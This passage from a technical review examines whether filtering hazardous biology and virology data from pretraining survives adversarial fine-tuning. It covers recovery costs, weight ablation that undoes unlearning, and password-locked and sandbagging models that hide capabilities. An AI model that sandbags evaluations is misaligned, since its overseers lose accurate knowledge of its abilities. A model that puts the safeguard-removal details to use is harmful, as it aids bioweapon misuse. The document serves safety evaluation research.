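O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on 80,000 examples for 10,000 steps. They compared this attack with those in ten earlier papers that had fine-tuned models of at least a billion parameters to bring out dual-use biology knowledge. Eight of the ten papers used 1,273 examples or fewer, including Deeb and Roger, who used 628. The other two used about 50,000 each. The longest run in any of the ten was 3,000 steps.

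The number of steps alone is a poor measure of how much fine-tuning was done, because a step may process one example or a hundred. Multiplying steps by batch size gives 160,000 examples processed for O'Brien and colleagues, 2.5 times the 64,000 for each of the two largest earlier attacks. This comparison is approximate because examples vary in length. It also counts the whole of each run, although some of the earlier attacks succeeded well before their runs ended. Wallace and colleagues reported extensive fine-tuning at about the same time, but gave no figures to compare.

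The attack was the largest of its kind with published figures, but its margin over other attacks was smaller than the contrast with circuit breaking might suggest. The claimed difference of more than an order of magnitude is in how long the defences lasted. The filtered models had not caught up by the end, so the experiment shows only that catching up takes more than 305 million tokens under these settings.

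A badly tuned attack makes any model look resistant, so the number of steps or tokens an attack needs depends on its settings as well as on the model. O'Brien and colleagues report results at a single learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. Mixing WikiText into the biology papers did not make their attack stronger, and they acknowledge that a better attack might extract more. Glarou and Jaggi measure resistance by the number of tokens to parity, and for each model they use the learning rate that reaches parity in the fewest steps. Their attack was slower when its optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, differed from the one used in pretraining.

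### Why filtering toxic text did not work as well

Filtering has worked less well when the aim is to change how a model behaves. Maini and colleagues (2025) trained models on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and Li and colleagues (a different Li from the one behind WMDP) ran similar experiments. Both teams found that after safety training, models pretrained on filtered data were sometimes easier to manipulate through prompts than those pretrained on unfiltered data. They proposed that a model may need to have seen harmful behaviour to avoid it.

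O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned two of Maini and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter models for about 1,200 steps on 3,900 harmful requests paired with answers that complied. They then tested the models on 250 other requests. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, graded each answer on whether it was an attempt to comply and how successful it was, with higher scores for more harmful answers.

| Attack | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
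|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Few-shot prompts | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.57 |

Without an attack, the filter appeared to work perfectly. After fine-tuning, its benefit was gone, and the small differences that remained were probably noise, since the test used only 250 requests. Few-shot prompting gave a worse result still. With worked examples in the prompt, the filtered model gave more harmful answers than the unfiltered one. Filtering helped somewhat when combined with circuit breaking. The model with both scored 0.38 after full fine-tuning and 0.41 after LoRA, compared with 0.51 and 0.56 for circuit breaking alone.

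O'Brien and colleagues explain the difference from biology by distinguishing knowledge from propensities, which are tendencies to respond in a certain way, such as rudeness or willingness to answer harmful requests. These require no rare facts, so a model can learn them from a few thousand examples and apply them to requests it has never seen. Facts about a virus are precise and come from a small share of the training documents. Learning one usually doesn't help a model learn the next, so an attacker has to supply them more or less one by one. On this account, Maini and colleagues may be right that models need to see some bad behaviour, but the idea does not extend to dangerous science.

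Work on smaller models is consistent with the part of this hypothesis about knowledge. Lee and colleagues (2025) used distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate another model, and reached similar conclusions about suppressing capabilities with filtered data. However, their models had at most 500 million parameters, and their attacks lasted no more than 500 steps.

The hypothesis is sensible, but the two sets of experiments differ in too many ways to confirm it. The biology models were four times as large and had no instruction training, while the toxicity models had been instruction-trained before the attack. One exam tested facts with fixed answers, and the other used a model to grade free text. The two also measured different kinds of success, since a model that complies with a harmful request can score well using knowledge that any model picks up from ordinary text. A cleaner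 test would filter both subjects out of the same pretraining data and fine-tune the resulting model on equal amounts of each.

Many dangerous capabilities also fall between the two categories. Finding a flaw in a computer program takes some specialised facts, but it depends heavily on general programming skill, which no developer would want to filter out. If the hypothesis is right, a filter should protect against such a capability only to the extent that the capability depends on facts the model can't work out or pick up elsewhere.

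## How much fine-tuning restores the capability, and what it costs

After fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology papers, the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues still trailed their unfiltered twin. A developer would want to know how much of the lost ground they had made up and what the rest would have cost. The recovered fraction, (F₁ − F₀) / (T₀ − F₀), answers the first question, with the untouched twin's score T₀ as the target. If R(b) is its value after a budget b of fine-tuning, the recovery cost is the smallest budget at which it reaches a stated threshold r:

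C(r) = min { b : R(b) ≥ r }

Evaluators count the budget in tokens, in dollars or in FLOPs (floating-point operations, the single steps of arithmetic that a processor performs).

The amount of fine-tuning needed depends heavily on the threshold for recovery, because learning curves usually flatten. Suppose, for illustration, that every 100 million tokens halve the remaining gap. Half the gap is gone after 100 million tokens, 90% after 332 million and 99% after 664 million, so an evaluator who requires 99% recovery will report more than six times as many tokens as one who requires half. The spacing of checkpoints (saved copies of the model) also matters, because evaluators score only these copies and learn only that the model reached the threshold somewhere between one and the next. Both measures also depend on how well the attack is tuned, so the measured amount of fine-tuning is an upper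 limit on what a more skilful attacker would need.

### A filter for viral proteins

The most detailed measurements of how much fine-tuning it takes to restore a filtered capability come from protein language models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, and these models learn to fill in masked letters. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) pretrained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the architecture of the widely used ESM-2 family. Each model trained on about 315 billion tokens, each roughly one amino acid.

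Their filters were nested, so each removed everything the narrower ones did. The narrowest removed proteins from human-infecting viruses, which made up 0.11% of the collection. A wider one covered viruses of all eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have nuclei) and removed 0.26%. Another removed all viral proteins (0.88%), and the widest also removed non-viral proteins that resemble viral ones (4.77% in total). At 3 billion parameters, they trained only the unfiltered model and those trained on data from the two widest filters.

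They evaluated the models in three ways. The first was loss on masked amino acids in 5,161 held-out viral proteins and 3,000 non-viral ones. The second was mutation-effect prediction, which uses thousands of altered versions of certain proteins that laboratories have made and tested for how well they work. The model ranks these versions by the probability it assigns them, and the score is the Spearman correlation between its ranking and the laboratory ranking, which is 1 for identical order and 0 for no relation. The third was contact prediction, in which a simple classifier uses the model's internal activity to predict which distant parts of a chain touch when the protein folds.

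Removing all viral proteins from the pretraining data raised the loss on them by 0.006 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) in the 8-million-parameter model and by 0.173 nats in the 3-billion-parameter model. Mutation ranking got clearly worse only in the two largest models, by 0.068 and 0.124. Contact precision fell by 2.8 percentage points in the 3-billion-parameter model. Loss on non-viral proteins changed by at most 0.008 nats at any model size, so the filter was selective.

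The effect was also uneven across virus families. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the rise in loss at 3 billion parameters, and they were the only family whose mutation scores clearly dropped. For the influenza family, the drop was only 0.018 over nine experiments, so a recovered fraction would have a denominator near zero and would mean very little.

### The price of parity

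Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the 434,907 viral proteins that the filters had removed. A full run took 5,000 steps and 1.31 billion tokens, about 0.4% of the pretraining budget. They counted a capability as recovered at the first checkpoint where the filtered model matched or beat the unfiltered model of the same size. The compute figures below are in exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ FLOPs) and start from the widest filter.

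| Parameters | Loss on viral proteins | Ranking of viral mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 35 million | under 0.04 | under 0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | under 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 4.8–7.1 |

To convert these figures to dollars, they assumed that an H100, a common training processor, runs at 34% of its peak speed and rents for 4 US dollars an hour. The most expensive case, 14 to 24 exaFLOPs, then takes 12 to 20 processor-hours and costs 47 to 79 dollars. Pretraining the same model took 240 times as many tokens as the whole fine-tuning run, so it would cost about 19,000 dollars by the same conversion. An attacker who starts from the filtered model therefore pays less than half a percent of the cost of pretraining an unfiltered one.

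The range from 47 to 79 dollars is wide because Maiwald and colleagues scored the 3-billion-parameter model at only four checkpoints for this measure. The model had not reached parity after 3,000 steps but had by 5,000. With their usual spacing of 500 steps, the range would have been about 8 dollars wide instead of 32.

The compute required rises steeply with model size in the table, partly because a larger model needs more arithmetic for each token. The 3-billion-parameter model uses 4.1 times as much per token as the 650-million one. Measured in tokens, parity on loss took between 260 and 390 million at 150 million parameters, between 920 million and 1.05 billion at 650 million, and between 790 million and 1.31 billion at 3 billion. The number of tokens clearly grew between the two smaller models, but the ranges for the two larger ones overlap, so it is unclear whether it grew again. For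 mutation ranking, it did grow between the two larger models, from at most 262 million tokens to at least 262 million. Maiwald and colleagues explain that larger models learn faster per step but start further behind. They pretrained each model only once, so some of the difference between sizes could be due to chance.

Longer pretraining would probably have raised the cost of restoring the capability. These models trained for 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2. At 650 million parameters, the widest filter's effect on viral loss grew from 0.058 nats after 25,000 steps to 0.147 after 150,000, and it was still growing.

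To test whether a recovered model that matches its unfiltered twin on average loss is also as useful, Maiwald and colleagues trained the unfiltered, filtered and recovered 3-billion-parameter models further on laboratory measurements of mutations. On viral experiments held out from this training, the recovered model finished within 0.001 of the unfiltered one, while the filtered model finished 0.063 behind. Some gaps remained in EVEREST, a benchmark with 45 viral experiments. After the full run, up to two experiments per model were still more than 0.05 below the twin, and the worst was 0.136 below. Fine-tuning also raised loss on non-viral proteins. At 650 million parameters, that loss had risen by 0.011 to 0.026 nats by the time viral performance recovered, which is more than the increase caused by the filter but far less than the gap that fine-tuning closed on viral proteins.

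### Different prices from the same run

The cost of restoring the capability depends on the measure used. With the same fine-tuning at 3 billion parameters, reaching parity on mutation ranking cost about 16 to 24 dollars, roughly a third of the cost of reaching parity on loss.

The choice of test proteins matters even more. The loss figures in the table are for phages, which infect bacteria, and some unclassified viruses. This group has the least to do with human disease and was the slowest to recover. For the 650-million-parameter model, reaching parity cost about $14 or $15 for this group and $4 to $6 for pathogens on official control lists. For the other human-infecting viruses, the model had already reached parity at the first checkpoint, after at most $2 of training. The lower figures are more relevant to a developer worried about human disease.

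The human-infecting group recovered fastest, even though the filter had damaged it most. Removing all viral proteins from the pretraining data raised the 650-million-parameter model's loss by 0.361 nats on this group and by only 0.029 on the phages. Retroviruses probably explain much of the fast recovery, since they dominate the group and a model may learn most of what they have in common from a modest number of examples. When Maiwald and colleagues left retroviruses out of both the fine-tuning data and the test, the rest of the group needed up to 2,000 steps to recover at this model size, compared with at most 500 with retroviruses included.

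### Parity with which twin?

All these costs are for catching up with the twin as it was after pretraining. Another of their experiments shows how much depends on that choice. They fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter models on laboratory measurements for non-viral proteins only, which the filter would have allowed, and tested them on viral mutations from a benchmark called ProteinGym. The filtered model's score rose from 0.141 to 0.214. The unfiltered twin had started 0.116 higher, at 0.257, so the recovered fraction is

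(0.214 − 0.141) / (0.257 − 0.141) = 0.63

Training on permitted data shrank the gap between the filtered model and its twin by only 22%, from 0.116 to 0.091, because it also raised the twin's score to 0.305. Ignoring the twin's rise would suggest that almost two thirds of the filter's benefit had disappeared.

Maiwald and colleagues repeated the comparison with a mixture of viral and non-viral measurements, and scored all the models again on 16 EVEREST experiments unrelated to the fine-tuning data.

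| Fine-tuning data | Test | Gap closed, untouched twin | Gap closed, twin with the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-viral | ProteinGym | 63% | 22% |
| Viral and non-viral | ProteinGym | 82% | 46% |
| Non-viral | EVEREST | 33% | 20% |
| Viral and non-viral | EVEREST | 51% | 39% |

With non-viral data, the recovered fraction nearly halves when the test changes from ProteinGym to EVEREST, but the figure for the equally tuned twin hardly changes. Much of the gain on ProteinGym was general improvement that the twin shared, as happened when the biology models were trained on multiple-choice items.

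The cost of 47 to 79 dollars may therefore understate what an attacker would have to spend before the filter stops making any difference. On the same two sets of viral mutations, the recovered model had overtaken the untouched twin by 0.025 and 0.066 before it was trained on any laboratory measurements. But further training on viral proteins would probably have improved the twin too, and Maiwald and colleagues did not run that comparison.

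### Why 305 million tokens fell short and 0.10 million sufficed

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that the attack tested by O'Brien and colleagues would reverse the safeguard for less than 100 dollars, using up to 305 million tokens to recover the 6.9-billion-parameter model's lost performance. In the original experiment, however, the filtered models had not fully recovered after 305 million tokens. Full recovery would therefore cost more than the attack they priced, by an unknown amount.

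The estimate is reasonable as the price of one run. O'Brien and colleagues reported 17 hours on two H200 processors, which could cover one run or all four. Maiwald and colleagues assume it covers all four, which gives about 10 processor-hours for a run that updates every weight, or 50 dollars at 5 dollars an hour. A rough calculation supports their figure. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the run needed 6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million operations, or 12.6 exaFLOPs, which would take one processor about 10 hours at 34% of peak speed. If the 17 hours covered a single run, that run would have cost 170 dollars.

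Glarou and Jaggi, who filtered medicine out of their models' pretraining data, reported parity after fine-tuning on 0.10 million tokens. That is less than half of one fine-tuning step in the protein study and about one three-thousandth of the amount that failed to restore parity in biology. The three experiments differ in almost every respect that affects how much fine-tuning recovery takes.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Glarou and Jaggi | Maiwald and colleagues |
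|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 6.9 billion parameters | 1.03 billion | 3 billion |
| Pretraining tokens per parameter | 80 | about 20 | about 105 |
| Removed subject | Biology related to weapons | Medicine | Viral proteins |
| Measure | Exam accuracy | Loss on medical papers | Loss on viral proteins |
| Attacker's learning rate | The same for every model | Best found for each model | The same for every model |
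| Tokens to parity | More than 305 million | 0.10 million | 790 million to 1.31 billion |

The measure probably explains most of the difference between the two language-model studies. The papers in the biology attack averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 0.10 million tokens is about 16 papers. That is too few to teach a small language model medicine, but it can pick up the style of a medical paper from them. Learning the style lowers the loss on every other medical paper but helps little with an exam.

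The two thresholds also differ in difficulty, even though both are the score of an untouched twin. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained on educational web pages and tested on biomedical research papers from PubMed. Their twin's training data covered medicine but probably included few research papers, so part of its loss came from unfamiliarity with their style, and a filtered model could pass the threshold by learning that style. O'Brien and colleagues included academic papers in the last stage of their twin's pretraining, so a filtered model has less to gain from learning style alone.

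The amount of pretraining supports the same conclusion. The medical twin was trained on 20 tokens per parameter and the biology twin on 80, so the medical twin had less opportunity to accumulate rare facts, and a twin that knows less is easier for the filtered model to match. In the protein models, the gap grew during pretraining, which is consistent with this. The tuning of the attacks also supports the conclusion, since only Glarou and Jaggi chose the learning rate separately for each model.

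How much each of these differences contributes is unknown, but the effect of the measure would be easy to isolate because O'Brien and colleagues released their models. Someone could repeat the biology attack and track the filtered model's loss on held-out papers alongside its exam score. If the loss fell below the twin's within a few hundred thousand tokens while the exam score lagged for hundreds of millions, most of the disagreement would come from the measure rather than the filters.

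The protein result shows that a figure above 305 million can also occur outside exams. The protein figure can't be compared directly with the others because an amino acid carries less information than a word.

### Fine-tuning without an unfiltered twin

Most released models have no counterpart trained on unfiltered data. Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, is one of them. Its developers trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on 110 genomes of harmful human-infecting viruses and, as a control, another copy on 181 phage genomes.

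On 12 human-infecting viruses held out from the fine-tuning, median perplexity was 3.83 for the original model, 3.73 for the control and 3.55 for the model trained on human-infecting viruses. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. DNA has four letters, so blind guessing gives a perplexity of 4, and all three models were close to that. On the 110 genomes used for training, perplexity fell to 2.16, but this may largely reflect memorisation.

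Black and colleagues also tested whether the models could identify mutations that help the COVID-19 virus escape antibodies. None of the models had trained on that virus. They scored each model by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen escape mutation ranks above a randomly chosen other mutation. The original model and the control did no better than the 0.5 expected by chance. The model trained on human-infecting viruses reached 0.59, compared with 0.8 for a tool built for this task.

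They conclude that fine-tuning can circumvent the exclusion of data. Their results show that it moves the model in that direction, though a valuable control shows that more than a third of the fall in perplexity also occurs with phages. Some of that shared fall may come from repairing damage, because they had cut the length of DNA the model could read from a million letters to 4,096 to fit it on their hardware. Without a twin, T₀ is missing, so nobody can calculate the recovered fraction. The fall from 3.83 to 3.55 could be most of what the filter took away or a small part of it.

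Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, attacked the same version of Evo 2 but used other reference points instead of a twin. For perplexity, the reference was the model's own score on harmless bacterial DNA of a kind it had trained on. When they fine-tuned on the other species of a viral genus, perplexity on the held-out species fell to that level within 50 steps, or 0.72 H100-hours. When they held out a whole genus, perplexity had not reached that level after 1,000 steps in one viral family, and 2,000 steps brought no significant improvement in another. The attack generalised much better to close relatives than to distant ones, so the same method could appear to need very little compute or to be ineffective, depending on which viruses were held out.

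The reference for mutation ranking was ESM-2, whose training data included viral proteins. Fine-tuning for 2,000 steps raised Evo 2's average correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, close to ESM-2's score. This took 28.9 H100-hours, which would cost about 116 dollars at 4 dollars an hour, compared with 3 dollars for the held-out species. But ESM-2 is a poor substitute for a version of Evo 2 trained without the filter. It works on proteins instead of DNA, and Maiwald and colleagues note that it does relatively badly on viruses compared with other protein models. The result therefore shows that the fine-tuned Evo 2 is about as good as an existing tool, but not that it has regained what the filter removed.

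If the unfiltered baseline is a different model, there may be no capability gap to measure even before adversarial fine-tuning. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares gpt-oss, an OpenAI open-weight model pretrained with less biology data, with o4-mini, which performs similarly on general benchmarks but did not have the same reduction. OpenAI's researchers expected the reduction to lower gpt-oss's biology scores, but the scores were in line with its general performance. Without an unfiltered gpt-oss for comparison, it is unclear whether the filter did little or some other difference between the models hid its effect.

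### What the dollar figures leave out

Maiwald and colleagues leave out the cost of finding and preparing the fine-tuning data. They consider the omission reasonable for proteins, because most of the relevant sequences are public. For text about weapons, the data may cost far more than the 50 dollars of processor time. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the WMDP datasets and tests together cost over 200,000 dollars to make, and infer that good fine-tuning data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert effort. This inference is uncertain, since part of the 200,000 dollars paid for exam questions, which an attacker doesn't need. Nobody has measured how much worse an attack becomes when its data are cheap and poorly chosen.

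The cost estimates also omit the expertise needed to set up the training run, notice when it is failing and fix it. O'Brien and colleagues doubt that the need for expertise protects a filter for long, because a person who can manage 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly manage several thousand. Language models may be lowering this barrier further. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* lists help with removing safeguards from open-weight biological models among the ways coding agents change the risk. It describes data filtering as slowing or deterring misuse, but not blocking it, when the data are public.

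The published figures also cover only the run that worked. An attacker has to find good settings first and pay for the runs that fail. The attacker also has no matching model trained on unfiltered data to compare against, so can't tell when to stop.

Other omissions make the estimates too high. Maiwald and colleagues assume a low processor speed and slightly overcount the arithmetic, and they tested only fine-tuning that updates all the weights. Other methods may need less compute. Wei and colleagues tried one that leaves Evo 2's weights unchanged. They trained a linear probe, a simple formula that turns a model's internal activity into a prediction, on 5,600 measured mutations. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.159 with the measurements, about what 28.9 hours of fine-tuning had achieved on a similar test. The same kind of probe on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model not trained on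 DNA sequences, reached about 0.104. Much of the Evo 2 probe's score therefore requires no knowledge of viral genomes, but extracting the rest took almost no compute.

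## When capability returns: dormant knowledge or new learning

A filtered model that answers virology questions correctly after fine-tuning on virology papers may have learned the answers from those papers. Or it may have learned them in pretraining, from documents the filter missed, and fine-tuning only made it produce them. The exam score can be the same either way. An attacker needs text containing every useful fact if the papers supplied the answers, but if the answers were already in the weights, fine-tuning on text about a few of the facts may be enough to recover the rest.

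### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger designed a test to distinguish dormant knowledge from new learning. The evaluator collects facts that the developer wanted to remove, choosing them so that knowing some doesn't help in guessing the others. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help in guessing that Pac-Man came out in 1980. The evaluator splits the facts at random into a training set T and a held-out set V, fine-tunes the model on T and tests it on V. Since T contains no information about V, a model that then does well on V must already have had those answers in its weights. The test assumes that suppression covers a whole subject, so training that undoes it for T also undoes it for V.

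They used four sets of facts: the years of 20th-century events, questions from MMLU, questions from WMDP, and the birth years of invented people. In each run the model trained on 628 facts and answered questions about another 157. Most experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: RMU; gradient difference, which raises the model's loss on the unwanted text while lowering it on text worth keeping; and training on random wrong answers. Unlearning used plain prose, while the later training and testing used multiple choice, so a method could not succeed just by damaging the model's ability to handle one format.

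Their recovery rate compares two models that have both trained on T:

(accuracy of the unlearned model on V) / (accuracy of the original model on V)

For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with all three methods. The measure doesn't subtract guessing, which makes recovery look more complete than it is. If the original model scored 60% (an invented figure), a model that knew nothing would still have a rate of 42%, because guessing gives 25% accuracy. A rate of 88% would put the unlearned model at 52.8%, which is 27.8 points above guessing, or 79% of the original model's 35-point margin. Even with this correction, most of the knowledge had survived unlearning. Making RMU strong enough to cut accuracy on the material worth keeping to 25% didn't help much, because training on T still brought accuracy on the dates back to a high level.

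The birth years allow the necessary control. Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen the invented people, trained it on T and tested it on V. Its best score was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Part of that six-point difference is probably luck, because they tried six learning rates, scored the model after each of six passes through the data and kept the best result. Keeping the best result will also have raised their other scores, but by far too little to produce the recovery they found.

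Deeb and Roger also taught a model all the birth years by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning. RMU again left most of the facts recoverable. With the other two methods the recovery rate was below 35%, so these may really have deleted the facts. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from a short fine-tuning run is shallow and easy to reverse. If so, an evaluation that teaches a model made-up facts and then tries to delete them will overstate how well the unlearning method works.

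In an earlier version of this experiment, training on T appeared to recover the deleted facts, which is the opposite result. The data in that version contained a few names twice, with different birth years. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for two of the three methods. They don't explain how the duplicates had this effect, but the change shows how much the result can depend on keeping T and V separate.

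### An invented example

Suppose, with invented numbers throughout, that an evaluator has 200 independent facts from the removed subject, each with a four-option question, and splits them into 100 training facts and 100 held-out facts. The unfiltered twin has learned 60 of the facts in each set and picks at random on the rest, so it scores about 70% on both. Three other models score 25% on both. The evaluator then fine-tunes all four models on the training facts.

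| Model | Training facts: before, after | Held-out facts: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered twin | 70, 98 | 70, 71 |
| Dormant knowledge | 25, 97 | 25, 68 |
| Facts absent | 25, 97 | 25, 25 |
| Learned only the test format | 25, 35 | 25, 35 |

Both models can memorise 100 answers, so their scores on the training facts don't show whether the knowledge was dormant or absent. The held-out scores do, with a gap of 43 points. The last model has memorised nothing but has learned that the longest option is often right, which helps equally with both sets. A real model would probably learn this pattern while also memorising the training facts, and would score 97 on the training facts and 35 on the held-out ones.

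A held-out score of 35 is hard to interpret. The model may be picking the longest option, or it may know 13 of the held-out facts because the filter missed a few documents (13 plus a quarter of the other 87 is about 35). The evaluator can distinguish the two by showing the options without the questions. A model that picks the longest option will still score 35, while one that knows 13 facts will drop to about 25. The score could also be due to chance. Random guessing on 100 four-option questions produces 35 or more correct answers about once in 60 tries, and an evaluator who tries dozens of settings and keeps the best is more likely to see such a score.

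### Fine-tuning on unrelated text, or on very little

Evaluators don't need to split the facts if they fine-tune on text that doesn't contain the answers, or on too little text to contain many of them. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) provides the early evidence. It used Zephyr-7B-β, a small open model that scores 64.4% on WMDP-Bio, to compare RMU with another unlearning method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), and with ordinary safety training that taught the model to refuse questions on the same subjects.

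| WMDP-Bio accuracy | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After 5 examples on the hazard | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| After 10 examples from the material to be kept | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

The material to be kept has no overlap with the hazardous set, yet fine-tuning the RMU model on ten examples from it raised the model's score by 31.7 points, or about 400 more correct answers on 1,273 questions. Ten examples can't teach 400 facts, especially when they don't cover the subject. Fine-tuning on 1,000 such examples returned all three models to their original level. The RMU model recovered more than the model trained only to refuse, so unlearning was no more durable than refusal training.

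Łucki and colleagues found even more direct evidence that the knowledge was still in the model. They identified 0.9% of the RMU model's weights as responsible for suppressing it, and accuracy rose to 54% when they removed those weights. Removing weights can't add facts about viruses, so the remaining weights must already have contained them.

O'Brien and colleagues got the opposite result on this kind of control. Their filtered models' scores didn't change after training on Wikipedia text.

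### Models that hide a capability on purpose

A model that still scores no better than guessing after fine-tuning may lack the facts, or the fine-tuning may have failed to bring them out. To find out how often fine-tuning fails in this way, researchers need models known to have the knowledge. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, made such models by training them to answer well when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The experimenters can use the password to see what the model can do, then try to get the same performance without it.

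On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Recovering it on multiple-choice questions from MMLU took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a one-letter answer carries less information than a page of code and is easier to memorise. WMDP-Bio is also multiple-choice, so an evaluator who fine-tunes on a handful of its questions could easily miss dormant knowledge. Greenblatt and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on one kind of problem unlocked other kinds, even some locked with a different password. The held-out-facts test depends on this kind of transfer.

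The transfer isn't guaranteed. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team build models that hid capabilities by deliberately underperforming on tests (sandbagging) and another team try to identify those models. One correct demonstration of a task restored full performance on that task in every model that was hiding it. A model called Cedar, which underperformed on many tasks, usually improved on all of them after a demonstration of one. Another model, Oak, underperformed only on a set of hacking challenges. A demonstration from a set of reasoning problems raised Oak's score on those problems by seven points but didn't improve its score on the hacking challenges. If the reasoning problems had been T and the hacking challenges V, the evaluator would have wrongly concluded that Oak couldn't do the hacking challenges. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that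 their test has the same weakness, because a method that hides each fact in a different part of the model could pass it without removing anything.

Taylor and colleagues also found errors in the other direction. After one demonstration of a hacking challenge, Oak gained about 35 points on the set, although the password raised its score by only 13. Models with no hidden ability sometimes gained ten points on other tests. On noughts and crosses, one demonstration took most models to nearly 100%, because the computer opponent always played the same moves and the model could repeat the winning sequence. A gain after very little training is therefore good evidence of dormant knowledge only when the training data is too small to contain the answers, as when ten passages are used before a test of 400 biology facts.

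The most recent results conflict on how reliable fine-tuning is. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, tested eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They adjusted the models' internal activity without changing any weights and recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked scores. Fine-tuning did equally well, and they regard it as the most reliable of the methods that change the weights. An adjustment derived from grade-school science questions also recovered hidden answers to WMDP questions. School science doesn't contain those answers, so this is a strong version of the held-out-facts test. But they derived the adjustment from the model's activity with the password present, and an evaluator with an unfamiliar model has no password.

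Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, had much less success with fine-tuning on two password-locked Mistral models. Training all the weights gave average scores of 28% and 18%, and LoRA gave 39% and 21%. Five worked examples in the prompt, without any training, gave 58% and 51%, so the models still had knowledge that fine-tuning mostly failed to recover. Results varied between runs by as much as 17 points either way. Fine-tuning may have done poorly partly because it used too few demonstrations. In a related experiment, they compared runs with four and sixteen demonstrations, far fewer than the hundreds that Greenblatt and colleagues needed for multiple choice.

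The two teams' methods also failed on different models. Niyigaba and colleagues brought a circuit-broken Mistral model up to 58% by fine-tuning all its weights. Le and colleagues tried adjusting the internal activity of a circuit-broken model, but this did not restore coherent answers, although the method had worked well on password locks. An evaluator who wants to argue that a filtered model lacks the facts should therefore use more than one method, and should first show that the same procedure works on a model known to contain the facts but not reveal them. A password-locked copy of the unfiltered twin would serve, although Taylor and colleagues caution that password locks may be easier to undo than suppression that arises in other ways.

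### Related facts, missed documents and permitted text

The birth years of invented people are independent by construction, but facts within a field such as biology share vocabulary and principles. A model that learns how one member of an enzyme family behaves can often guess how its relatives behave, and its held-out score then rises through new learning rather than dormant knowledge. WMDP has this problem in a crude form. Several of its questions draw on the same piece of information, and one about the software of a 2014 Jeep appears twice. Deeb and Roger judged the original benchmark unsuitable for their test. Their cleaned version keeps only 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions, though they say that most of the discarded questions were probably fine.

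The test works best with arbitrary facts, such as dates or measured values, that a model can't infer from general principles. But attackers often want an ability to solve problems, and recall of such facts may be a poor proxy for that. Deeb and Roger say their method can't assess an ability like programming, because nobody can divide it into parts where knowing one doesn't help with another.

A filter that misses documents leaves a different kind of dormant knowledge than unlearning does. An unlearned model once knew the facts well, and later training suppressed them. A filtered model that saw a fact on one leaked page probably stored it weakly, and training on T has no suppression to undo. Its held-out score could stay near guessing even though the weights contain a trace of the fact. A flat score on V is therefore weaker evidence that knowledge is absent for a filtered model than for an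 unlearned one, though a trace that no test can bring out is of little use to an attacker.

The design of the filter affects how likely such traces are. Rathi and Radford warn that models which learn efficiently might pick up a subject from a few mislabelled examples. They also compare two ways of filtering single tokens. One replaces each hazardous token with a placeholder. The other leaves the token in the text but does not train the model to predict it, so the model still reads it while learning to predict the words that follow. They note that the second method may let the model form some internal representation of the hazardous material without being trained to produce it.

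Permitted text may also imply a removed fact. If a filter deletes every statement that Ana is Carl's grandmother but leaves "Ana is Ben's mother" and "Ben is Carl's father", the model can still deduce the fact from what remains. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) tests this with synthetic family relationships, and reports that current unlearning methods can't prevent even one fact from being deduced from the others without also damaging the model's usefulness. Training never stored such a fact in a filtered model, but it did store the premises. Fine-tuning on facts about other grandmothers could teach the model to draw the conclusion, and its score on held-out grandmothers would rise as if the knowledge had been dormant. How often this happens with real hazards is part of the open problem that Casper and colleagues raised. An evaluator can at least test the premises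 separately, and set aside held-out facts that follow from text the filter allows.

### What each pattern of results supports

These difficulties limit what an evaluator can conclude from the scores.

| Result | Most reasonable inference |
|---|---|
| T rises and V reaches the twin's level, while a model known to lack the facts stays near guessing | V was in the weights |
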